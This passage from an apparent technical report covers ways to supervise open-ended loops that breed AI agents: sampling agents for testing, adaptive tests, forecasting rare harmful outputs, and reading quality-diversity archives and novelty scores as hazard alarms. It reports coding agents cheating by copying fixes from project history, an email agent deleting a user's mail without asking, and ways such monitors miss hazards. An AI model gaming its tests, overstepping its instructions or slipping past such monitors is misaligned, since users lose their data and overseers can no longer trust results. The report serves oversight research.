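Each flagged agent was certain to be tested, so it counts once. Each randomly selected agent counts as 425/20, or about 21, agents. The estimate is therefore six hazardous agents, or 1.2%. The estimate is right on average, even if the predictions are poor, as long as every agent has some chance of being tested and the full test makes no mistakes.

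Although the estimate is right on average, it can be far off on any single day. One positive result among the 20 random tests would have raised it from 6 to 27, and 20 clean results are compatible with nearly 60 hazardous agents among the 425 that the screen passed. A poor predictor can also increase the number of checks needed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a related method that uses a small set of checked cases to correct a model's predictions. In its analysis of deforestation, the method with a weak predictor needed 40 checked cases to reach a conclusion that took 35 without any predictions.

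### Shorter tests for each agent

Testers can also save money by asking each agent fewer questions. In an adaptive test, a method long used in school examinations, the tester chooses the next question based on the agent's answers so far. A question that is very easy or very hard for the agent wastes money because the tester can already guess the result.

The usual model gives each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the question separates weak from strong agents. An agent with ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

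$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

and the answer provides information $a^2P(1-P)$ about the agent's ability. This is greatest when the question is exactly as hard as the agent is able. For questions with $a=1$, forty well-matched ones measure ability as precisely as about 220 that are three units too hard.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe a complete procedure:

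1. Estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the past answers of many models.
2. Start with a question of middling difficulty.
3. After each answer, update the estimate of the model's ability.
4. Pick the next question at random from the five that would now provide the most information.
5. Stop once the estimate is precise enough, but ask at least 30 questions and at most 500.

On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, 41 of 5,600 questions were enough to estimate a model's ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 for near-random models to about 3 for very capable ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive tests during training, which is closer to what a tripwire needs. They tested successive versions of six models and got steadier, more valid results on the knowledge benchmark MMLU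 than with random questions, using fifty times fewer questions. In their simulated training run, the most informative questions went from very easy at the start to very hard at the end, so a short, fixed test would have become less informative as the model improved.

The savings depend on first estimating the questions' properties, which Hofmann and colleagues did with 102 models and Li and colleagues with more than 3,000. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a question bank calibrated this way may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that need comprehensive coverage. Fifty cyber exercises that a few dozen agents have attempted provide little data for calibration. A random subset of the questions needs no calibration. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that such subsets often do well but give unstable results.

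A single ability score can also hide an agent with one strange, dangerous skill, which is the kind supervisors most want to find. If the agent fails the easy exercises, an adaptive test gives it more easy ones and may never offer the hard exercise it would have solved, so the agent looks weak. Supervisors could reduce this risk by giving every agent a few of the hardest exercises, whatever its earlier results. They could also match the other exercises to the trigger level rather than to the agent's ability, because they only need to know which side of the trigger the agent is on.

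Reusing a parent's results saves even more. If a child differs from its parent only in how it formats text, repeating every biology question seems pointless, and supervisors could rerun only the tests that the change might affect. The difficulty is knowing which those are. Suppose that each generation has a 1% chance of gaining a hazardous skill that the partial tests don't cover. After ten generations of reused results, the chance that the lineage has gained one is

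$$1-0.99^{10}\approx9.6\%.$$

A parent's score can also be a poor guide to what its descendants can do. In the Mistral family, Kahana and colleagues found a descendant that solved 80.7% of a set of mathematics problems, while the best official version solved 40.6%. It makes sense to limit how many generations can rely on the same full test, and to run a new one whenever a child outscores its parent by a wide margin.

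### Learning from weaker agents

Even a full test of an agent that misbehaves may find nothing, because the misbehavior can be very rare. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem using simulated cars that could crash and simulated humanoids that could fall. After 300,000 training attempts, one typical humanoid fell once in every 110,000 attempts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more attempts than the humanoid had in training.

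Their idea was to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often and in similar ways. Using records from training, they taught a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. They then drew many possible starts, ran the agent only from the one that looked riskiest, and repeated this until it failed. These are the median results over five agents in each setting:

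| Setting | Random attempts per failure | Guided attempts per failure | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

To estimate how often the agent fails, they corrected for the biased choice of starts, much as in the earlier example. Choosing starts in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk gives the most precise estimate, so a start that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should come up ten times as often. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

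They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so its results didn't show which was safest. This problem will probably be common in an archive, where hundreds of agents may have no recorded failures only because nobody has tested them enough.

Replaying the situations in which earlier versions had failed was simpler but much less reliable. One humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations but still fell in others. In the driving experiment, fewer than 20 of the old situations were usable, and none caused a crash. A supervisor who tests new agents only on situations where earlier versions failed could miss every new failure.

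The 2018 method works better for propensities than for capabilities. If the weaker agents in an archive break rules clumsily and often, their records could show where a more careful descendant might break them too. But weaker agents are usually worse at dangerous skills, so they provide few or no examples of success. Partial successes, such as completing the first few steps of a cyber attack, might help. The method also fails if the new agent goes wrong in ways its ancestors never did, which is a real possibility in a loop that rewards novelty.

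### Forecasting behaviour that no test has shown

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and elsewhere, try to predict rare behaviour before anyone has observed it. A model that refuses a harmful request today may comply on the thousandth try, so each prompt has some probability $p$ of producing the bad behaviour, even if nobody has seen it do so. The researchers measure $p$ for a small sample of prompts, convert it to a score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and plot the ten highest scores against how rare each one is. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of prompts.

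In a made-up example, the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in a million tries and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. $-\ln p$ therefore falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the straight line means it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60, so a small test that finds no failures can still be used to predict a serious one.

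Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error for the worst case was 5 percentage points.

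Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of full answers was too expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) introduces a way to measure the probability of harmful answers in general with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method alters a model's internal activity to make it less safe, samples from the altered version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Five hundred samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The paper also shows that a single try reveals little about how a model responds over many tries. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries.

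A more serious problem is that the sample may not contain the worst kind of prompt. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the 2025 forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and predicted how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In another experiment, where users try to extract a password, Schwarzer and Niekum made 0.32% of the prompts much more effective than the rest. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, so a line fitted to it cannot predict their effect in a set of 891, which usually contains at least one.

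Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model until the forecast fits, and this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments. They warn that the training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so testers should also check the model with measures that the training never used. In an open-ended loop, this training would also make a held-back test useless as an independent check.

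Other methods search for severe behaviour in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs a set of prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, generates similar ones and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. Red teaming, in which testers hunt for failures by any means, also finds bad cases but doesn't measure how common they are. The staged method needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the model's internals. However, the paper applies it only to excessively long or repetitive answers, and the probabilities refer to artificial prompts. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, so it would be little use for a task that an agent either passes or fails.

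For even rarer events, estimation methods err in different directions. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small language models. Some methods often found no examples and estimated zero, while another tended to estimate too high. The better method depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. For a tripwire on a catastrophic skill, an estimate that errs on the high side is probably better, as long as false alarms don't stop the loop every week.

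All this work studies one fixed model across many prompts. Supervisors could apply it to a single frozen agent, for example before letting that agent become a parent. Using it to predict the worst of the next 10,000 agents from the last 500 is much more doubtful. The 2025 forecast assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, but an open-ended loop is designed to produce agents outside that distribution.

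### Why some tests must stay random

Every method of choosing which agents to test relies on some idea of what a dangerous agent looks like, and a new kind of agent may not fit it. Shortened benchmarks have a similar problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) compares ways of estimating a model's full score from a tenth of the questions. On models unlike those used to design the methods, a plain random sample of questions did better than every structured method except one that corrects for bias. That result is about choosing questions, but choosing agents by their resemblance to past cases has the same weakness.

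Random tests also limit the damage from a bad predictor. Uesato and colleagues suggest running guided and random tests side by side and relying on the random ones if they find several failures. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone. Supervisors also need random tests to find out that a screen has stopped working, since agents that it wrongly passes would otherwise never get a full test. The results can help retrain the screen.

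The number of random tests determines how quickly this happens. Suppose the loop starts making five hazardous agents a day of a kind that the screen never flags. With 20 random tests a day among the 425 unflagged agents, supervisors have about a 21% chance of testing one of the five on any given day and a 91% chance over ten days, by which time the loop has made about 50. If supervisors cut the random tests to five a day so they could test more of the suspicious agents, the ten-day chance would fall to 45%.

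## Behavioural descriptors and the archive as warning signals

In the example run, supervisors can fully test only 50 of the 500 agents the loop makes each day. They may still learn something about the other 450 from the archive. Many open-ended loops record how each agent behaves and use that record to decide which agents to keep. This approach, called quality-diversity search, looks for a large collection of good solutions that behave differently from each other, rather than the single best one.

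### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites. Its users choose a score and a behavioural descriptor, which is a short list of numbers that summarises how an agent behaves, apart from how well it does. They divide the range of each number into intervals, so that the possible behaviours form a grid of cells. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, start with some random agents and then repeat these steps:

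1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the agent in it.
2. Run the copy, and record its score and its descriptor.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
4. If the cell is empty, or the copy outscores the occupant, store the copy there. Discard the loser.

An agent competes only with agents that behave like it, so a weak agent can survive if nothing else behaves the same way.

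In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used the method to give a six-legged robot a stock of gaits. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, which makes $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. After 40 million simulated trials, the archive held about 13,000 gaits. When the real robot lost a leg, it could usually search for about a minute and find a gait that still worked.

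Developers now use the same method with language models. OpenEvolve, which *GAE* (2026) describes, keeps the best program a language model has written for each cell, and *DéjàQ* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to the questions a model trains on. *EliteReplay* (2026) collects varied solutions for training, and its number of filled cells rose from 1,132 to 2,708 in eight rounds of changes.

### Four signals

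The loop has to compute descriptors anyway, so supervisors can read them with almost no extra work. In MAP-Elites, a filled cell never becomes empty again, so the grid is a lasting record of every kind of behaviour the loop has produced, as far as the descriptor distinguishes them.

Researchers usually summarise an archive with two numbers, which Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, define as coverage (the fraction of cells filled) and the QD-score (the sum of the occupants' scores). Neither works as an alarm, because both rise when the loop is doing its job. Supervisors get more out of the archive if they mark some cells as hazardous beforehand and watch for these signals:

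| Signal | What it may mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First entry into a hazardous cell | An agent has shown the behaviour | One unusual run |
| Rising scores in nearby cells | Agents close to the hazard are becoming more competent | All agents are improving |
| A burst of newly filled cells | A new tool or skill has opened up new behaviour | The tasks have changed |
| A lineage moving steadily towards hazardous cells | Selection favours the hazardous direction | The lineage had nowhere else to go |

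Some evidence supports watching the cells near a hazardous one. In preliminary experiments with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most agents in the archive had parents from the same region of the grid, and none of those they sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But many high-scoring agents had parents a medium distance away, so a hazardous cell could fill before its immediate neighbours show anything unusual. They also traced the full ancestry of four agents and found long paths through many different regions, so a lineage that is now far from any hazard may later have descendants close to one.

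### A small grid

Suppose supervisors describe each agent by the number of outside systems it contacts and the share of its actions that it cannot undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file without a backup. The table shows the best score in each cell at the start and end of a week. H marks the three cells the supervisors consider hazardous.

| Outside systems | Under 1% irreversible | 1–5% | 5–20% | Over 20% |
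|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 → 58 | 47 → 50 | 31 → 33 | empty |
| 1–2 | 49 → 57 | 44 → 52 | 28 → 36 | empty → 22 |
| 3–9 | 35 → 41 | 30 → 43 | empty → 39 | empty (H) |
| 10 or more | empty → 18 | empty → 24 | empty → 15 (H) | empty (H) |

The first three signals are all present. An agent has entered a hazardous cell. Among the cells that were already filled, the one that rose most, by 13 points, is two steps from the hazardous one. The number of filled cells has grown from 8 to 13 in a week.

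The agent's score of 15 doesn't show that it is safe, because the score measures how well it does its ordinary tasks, and an agent can be bad at those while doing a lot of damage. A low score also does little to limit the agent's number of offspring, because MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells. With 13 cells filled, the new agent will be the parent of about $500/13\approx38$ of the next day's 500 agents.

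To measure the fourth signal, supervisors can compare how far a lineage has moved with how far it has travelled. If $b_0,b_1,\dots,b_k$ are the positions of an ancestor and its successive descendants on the grid, the straightness of the path is

$$\frac{\lVert b_k-b_0\rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b_i-b_{i-1}\rVert}.$$

A straight path scores 1, and a random walk of $k$ equal steps scores roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. Suppose the lineage of the agent in the hazardous cell started in the top left corner and moved one cell diagonally down and right, then one down, one right and one down. It travelled about 4.4 cells and ended 3.6 from its start, so its straightness is 0.82, compared with about 0.5 for a random walk of four steps. This is only weak evidence of a trend, since a lineage that starts in a corner can only move away from it. A better comparison is with other lineages from the same corner.

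These signals record what agents did on ordinary tasks, so they are closer to a propensity test than to a capability test. An agent that could break into ten servers but has had no reason to will stay in the top row. The archive is better suited to choosing which agents get the $200 test. A sensible rule might be to run the full test on the first agent to enter a hazardous cell, and to draw no parents from that cell until the results are in.

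### Who writes the descriptors

Handwritten descriptors are the easiest to interpret, because "number of outside systems contacted" means the same thing on day 100 as on day 1. A tripwire needs a descriptor that measures the particular hazard. The exact choice hardly mattered in Cully and colleagues' work, because a damaged robot needs only a good variety of gaits to try. They got similar results when they described the robot's gaits in other ways, including with six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63.

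Other methods learn descriptors from data. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) presents AURORA, which trains a neural network to compress raw records, such as a camera image of the robot, into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. AURORA retrains the network after 10 iterations, then after 30, 60, 100 and so on, and each time recomputes every stored agent's descriptor.

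Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on three simulated robot tasks, with 20 runs of each version. They measured coverage on a grid based on a handwritten descriptor, the robot's or puck's final position. AURORA covered almost as much of the grid as a search that used this descriptor directly. It also found behaviour that the descriptor ignored. In some runs, the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back.

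AutoQD, from Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, starts from how often an agent takes each action in each situation. It converts these frequencies into a long list of numbers, arranged so that agents that behave differently end up far apart. It then keeps the few directions in which the agents vary most, giving more weight to agents with high scores. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared it with handwritten descriptors and AURORA on six simulated walking and swimming tasks. These are the average QD-scores over three runs, in units of 10,000, all measured on the handwritten grid:

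| Task | Handwritten | AURORA | AutoQD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 182.6 | 5.6 | 361.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.9 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Hopper | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Swimmer | 11.1 | 8.1 | 21.3 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

AutoQD scored highest on every task, even though the handwritten version was searching the same grid used for scoring. AURORA did much worse here than in its developers' experiments, which used different tasks and a different search algorithm, so neither result is much evidence of how it would do elsewhere. AutoQD also had weaknesses. On Walker2d, it seemed to put too much weight on the foot joints and missed gaits in which the robot lifts its legs fully. On HalfCheetah, it found many slow ways of sliding forward.

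A language model can also write the descriptors. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, gave GPT-4o a one-line task for a robot arm, such as grasping a mug. The model proposed four moments to measure, such as the first contact with the mug, and four things to measure, such as the position of the gripper. Combining them gives 16 descriptors, and the search keeps a separate grid for each. The table shows how many different successful approaches each method found, counted in cells of an expert's descriptor, with the standard deviation over five runs:

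| Task | Expert's descriptor | One model-written descriptor | Many model-written descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 ± 2.9 | 140.5 ± 12.3 | 375.5 ± 180.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 ± 15.0 | 97.0 ± 13.6 | 334.4 ± 154.1 |
| Turn on a tap | 85.0 ± 0 | 85.0 ± 0 | 85.0 ± 0 |
| Push a mug | 109.8 ± 1.6 | 137.6 ± 4.1 | 140.6 ± 5.7 |

Runs that used many descriptors found the most on the two hardest tasks, but results varied enormously between runs. The language model also wrote the score and the test of success, so the results can't be attributed to the descriptors alone. Garrabé and colleagues expect that the expert's descriptor would eventually do better on this measure than the single model-written one in longer runs. For a supervisor, the model-written descriptors are probably attractive mainly because they are short programs that a person can read and correct, whereas the numbers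 that AURORA learns come with no such explanation.

All these experiments come from robotics and measure how much a search finds. None tested whether a supervisor would spot a hazard sooner with one kind of descriptor than with another.

### Using the same search to find failures

Quality-diversity search can also look for different ways a trained agent fails. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) kept the agent fixed and varied its starting situation. Their version of MAP-Elites grouped starting situations into cells by how the agent behaved, and kept the one with the lowest reward in each cell. For a simulated moon lander, the behavioural descriptor was the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

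They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated everything ten times. MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures than random testing on the lander, 30% more on a two-legged walker and up to 12% more on a taxi that had to pick up a passenger. Its failures also filled 189% more cells than random testing's on the lander, but about the same number on the other two tasks.

Novelty search, which ignores the score and looks only for new behaviour, was less consistent than MAP-Elites. With four different descriptors for the walker, its results ranged from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites beat random testing with all four, though by only 11.5% with the worst. A poor descriptor therefore does more harm to a search that relies on it alone.

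The lander results also show how a descriptor can exaggerate variety. The failed landings filled many more cells than those in random testing, but their final states were up to 30% less spread out. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Someone counting filled cells would have reported what was arguably one kind of failure as many.

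### What the archive hides

A hazard that the descriptor doesn't measure won't show up in the archive. An agent that contacts one outside system, copies a list of passwords and changes nothing would land in one of the safest-looking cells of the small grid. Summaries over a whole run can also leave out important behaviour. In *QED*, a study of robot swarms, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) warn that averages may fail to capture how robots interact from moment to moment. An average would likewise hide an agent that takes a thousand careful actions and then wipes a disk.

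The archive also omits every agent that a cell's current occupant beat. If one agent in a cell scores 57, and another scores 55 but has learned to break into servers, the archive keeps only the first. The second may already have children elsewhere in the grid if it held the cell earlier. A search can discard a very large number of agents this way. Cully and colleagues kept fewer than one in 3,000 of the gaits they tried.

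Archives without fixed cells have the same problem. In *From Admission to Retention*, Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) studied an archive that regularly ranks all agents by how far they are from equally good or better ones, and drops those at the bottom. Only about 4% to 13% of new agents got in, depending on the task. Agents with few generations of ancestors were more likely to have children that got in, but those with many were more likely to have children that were still there 1,000 generations later. In the clearest case, comparing the length of two parents' ancestries identified the one with the lasting child about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a supervisor who looks only at the newest entries gets a poor idea of which agents will shape the archive later.

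The remedy is to log every agent the loop runs, with its parent and descriptor, whether or not the archive keeps it. Supervisors can then build their own grid from the log and keep the most worrying agent in each cell instead of the best one. Storing the log takes few resources compared with running the agents.

The meaning of learned descriptors changes during a run. Each time AURORA retrains its network, the agents' positions in the archive change. A cell that supervisors marked as hazardous may later contain harmless agents, and a burst of newly filled cells may result only from the retraining. AURORA can also lose agents when it updates its archive, because some no longer count as different enough to keep.

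Freezing the network would keep the meaning constant, but a frozen network gradually stops describing what the agents do. When Grillotti and Cully retrained too rarely, coverage on the six-legged robot fell significantly. Developers also have good reasons to retrain often. Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues found that regular retraining prevented stagnation in a search for new synthesised sounds (*Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces*, 2025). Supervisors could let the loop retrain its descriptor while they keep a frozen copy for their own grid, and store the raw records so that they can recompute everything when they replace the copy. This is easier with AutoQD, which keeps the long list of numbers the same and changes only how it shortens the list.

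Finally, a single evaluation is noisy. Suppose that each agent takes 40 actions while the loop is scoring it. An agent that normally takes irreversible actions 10% of the time will exceed 20% in about 1.5% of evaluations, just by chance. That sounds rare, but among 200 such agents the chance that at least one of them lands in the wrong column is

$$1-(1-0.0155)^{200}\approx96\%.$$

The first agent to enter a hazardous cell will often be there by accident. Running it again before raising the alarm takes little compute and removes most of these errors. A dangerous agent that happened to behave well is harder to catch, because nobody reruns it. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis note that AutoQD may need many runs per agent in very random environments. Mazouni and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the random events in their simulators, which may not be possible in a loop whose agents use real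 software.

### The trap of rewarding hazard

It would be a serious mistake for a developer to record hazardous behaviour by adding "share of irreversible actions" to the descriptors that the loop already uses. Quality-diversity search tries to fill every cell, so if some cells represent hazardous behaviour, the loop will search for agents that show it.

Mouret and Clune used this property deliberately. In earlier work, Clune and others had evolved soft robots from several materials, one of them stiff like bone. They tried many settings to get evolution to use more of the bone, but it rarely did. In the new experiments, Mouret and Clune made the amount of bone one of the axes of the grid, so the search looked for the best robot at every level of bone. If the axis were the number of irreversible actions instead, the same method would produce agents at every level of recklessness.

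A similar axis already exists in a computer game. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had language models evolve programs that fight for control of a virtual machine. *DEI* (2026), which builds on that work, sorts the programs partly by how much of the machine's memory they read, write or execute, so the search looks for programs at every level, including those that touch nearly all of it. This is harmless inside a game, but the same axis would be dangerous for coding agents with access to other people's files.

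MAP-Elites accepts any agent into an empty cell, however badly it scores, so an empty hazardous cell is one of the easiest places for a new agent to survive. Once all 16 cells of the small grid are full, three in every 16 parents come from hazardous cells, so about 94 of the 500 new agents each day have parents from those cells.

Supervisors can avoid this by keeping two grids. One has harmless axes, and the loop uses it to choose which candidates to keep and build on. The other has the hazard axes and is used only to record candidates. Mouret and Clune did something similar when they compared MAP-Elites with other algorithms, some of which didn't use a grid. They logged every candidate those algorithms tried and sorted the candidates into a grid afterwards. Garrabé and colleagues also keep separate grids, but their search draws parents from all of them. Supervisors would have to exclude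 the hazard grid from that step.

Separate grids don't remove the pressure entirely, because a harmless axis can correlate with a hazardous one. If the loop rewards variety in the number of tools agents use, some agents will use many tools and will probably contact many outside systems too. Supervisors can check for this by comparing the two grids. If the hazardous cells fill mostly with agents from one end of a harmless axis, the developers should narrow or drop that axis.

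When descriptors are learned, developers can't be sure that none of them measures the hazard. AURORA and AutoQD build their descriptors from differences between agents. If agents start to vary in how many systems they contact, the next retraining may turn that difference into a descriptor, and the loop will then reward it. AutoQD's weighting makes this more likely when the hazardous agents score well. Handwritten descriptors seem much safer here, even if searches that use them find less.

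Recording hazardous cells without rewarding the loop for filling them also makes an empty cell less informative. In Mouret and Clune's comparison, the algorithms that weren't trying to fill the grid covered significantly less of it, so an empty hazardous cell may mean only that the loop hasn't searched there. Supervisors could learn more by using Mazouni and colleagues' method to search for situations that push a frozen copy of an agent into the hazardous cells. This would produce a collection of situations rather than a population of hazardous agents, provided nobody feeds those situations back to the loop as training tasks.

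## Detecting kinds of skill that nobody listed in advance

Hazard grids and test batteries show only the hazards that their designers chose to measure. An agent could pass every test and still have learned a dangerous skill that nobody had thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes this point about the standard tests for new models, which cover only risks that people have already imagined.

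A judge model, a foundation model that grades or describes another system's behaviour, won't necessarily detect skills that nobody listed in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to fix a bug but looked up the finished fix in the project's version history. When the researchers showed one of these lookups to Claude Opus 4.6, the model labelled it "a routine investigation step". It flagged the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

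### Measuring how new a behaviour is

To compare behaviour automatically, supervisors first have to turn it into numbers:

1. Cut an agent's log into single actions.
2. Have a model summarise each action in general terms, such as "read the project's history", so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get similar summaries.
3. Convert each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers, with an embedding model that gives similar texts similar vectors.

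These vectors resemble learned descriptors, except that each one covers a single action. A simple novelty score for an action $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ nearest known examples $x_1,\dots,x_k$:

$$N(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_i\rVert.$$

If the three nearest examples are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, the score is 0.3. Supervisors can set the alarm at a level that only 1% of known actions exceed. They should add an action to the known examples only after somebody has cleared it, because otherwise the first dangerous action makes the next one look familiar.

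Another approach is to train a model to predict each action $a_t$ from the ones before it, and then measure how surprised the model is:

$$S=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Each action to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and each one at 1% adds 4.6. This can catch familiar actions in an unfamiliar order, which distances between single actions miss. However, an agent that acts at random also scores high, because its actions are hard to predict. Averaging can hide a single strange action in a log of a thousand, so the highest single value is worth recording too.

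Supervisors can also compare two checkpoints, meaning states of the loop at different times. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, places the vectors on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group of agents fills each part of it. With two groups, the signal at a point $p$ is

$$\Delta(p)=f_{\text{new}}(p)-f_{\text{old}}(p),$$

where $f$ is the density. If 2% of the new agents' actions involve reading a project's history, compared with 0.1% of the old agents' actions, that part of the map stands out. A person then reads a few examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

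Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating on three coding benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Outlier detection | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 87 | 29 |

Outlier detection ranks actions by how poorly they fit the clusters of the other groups, which makes it the closest method to a pure novelty score. On SWE-bench it was three times slower than reading at random, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. It can't distinguish a one-off oddity from a new habit that many runs share. Comparing groups made a large difference on only one benchmark, but it was never worse than the alternatives.

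These experiments compared different models or different tasks, not stages of an open-ended loop. The method also gives a weak signal when both groups misbehave equally often, so supervisors of a loop should compare new agents with those from before the loop started as well as with last week's. Something that happens in only one run may not form a visible cluster, so the method could miss it.

Anthropic describes a tool that makes a similar comparison between the internals of two models. For example, it found a feature that controlled pro-government censorship in a Chinese model and was absent from an American one. Such a tool could detect changes in a loop that retrains its models, but not in one like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which doesn't retrain them.

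### New and dangerous are different questions

A familiar action can do a lot of damage in the wrong place, while a new way of sorting files is harmless. Sheth and colleagues relay a report about an OpenClaw agent that started deleting its user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first. Email agents delete messages all the time, so a novelty score for single actions would probably have stayed low.

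An alarm that responds only to novelty is especially unsuitable for an open-ended loop, which by definition keeps surprising any observer who stops learning. If supervisors freeze the prediction model and the threshold, the alarm will keep going off for as long as the loop works properly. Updating the model reduces alarms for a while, but the loop is designed to keep producing behaviour that is new to the updated model too.

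Comparing checkpoints has the same problem. Anthropic warns that a single comparison of two models can flag thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety. Novelty signals are therefore best used to choose what to examine, and a separate method is needed to determine whether it is dangerous.

### Having one model explore another

Watching logs reveals only what agents happen to do. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, try to find out what a model can do by having another model invent tasks for it. They call the inventor the scientist and the model under test the subject. In their main experiment, GPT-4o played both roles, and each round went as follows:

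1. The scientist sees some tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It proposes a new type of task as a short program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring method. It can revise the proposal after seeing how the subject does.
3. GPT-4o compares the proposal with the five most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the proposal is discarded.
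4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program scores the tasks with a single correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. The task goes into the archive as a capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or as a failure if it consistently fails.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including legal drafting, music and spatial puzzles. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12. The experiment cost $450, or about $0.09 per round and $0.34 per task that passed the filter.

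Lu and colleagues then had human reviewers check the results. The reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automatic scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of successes identified by the automatic scoring that were real with the share of real successes that it identified.

Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. According to the human raters, GPT-4o succeeded much less often as tasks got harder, but the automatic success rate hardly changed. The raters were not a perfect standard either, since they had at most two minutes per task. Still, the scores are least reliable on hard tasks, which are the ones that most interest a supervisor looking for new skills.

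Even one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks wrong. GPT-4o, the subject, had to describe an object from three drawings, two of which showed a triangular top on a four-sided base. It described a plain pyramid and gave its height as both 3 and 5 units. The drawings better fit a box with a pyramid-shaped roof. For a capability tripwire, a judge that is too generous at least errs on the side of caution, but somebody still has to check the false alarms.

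### How complete is the search?

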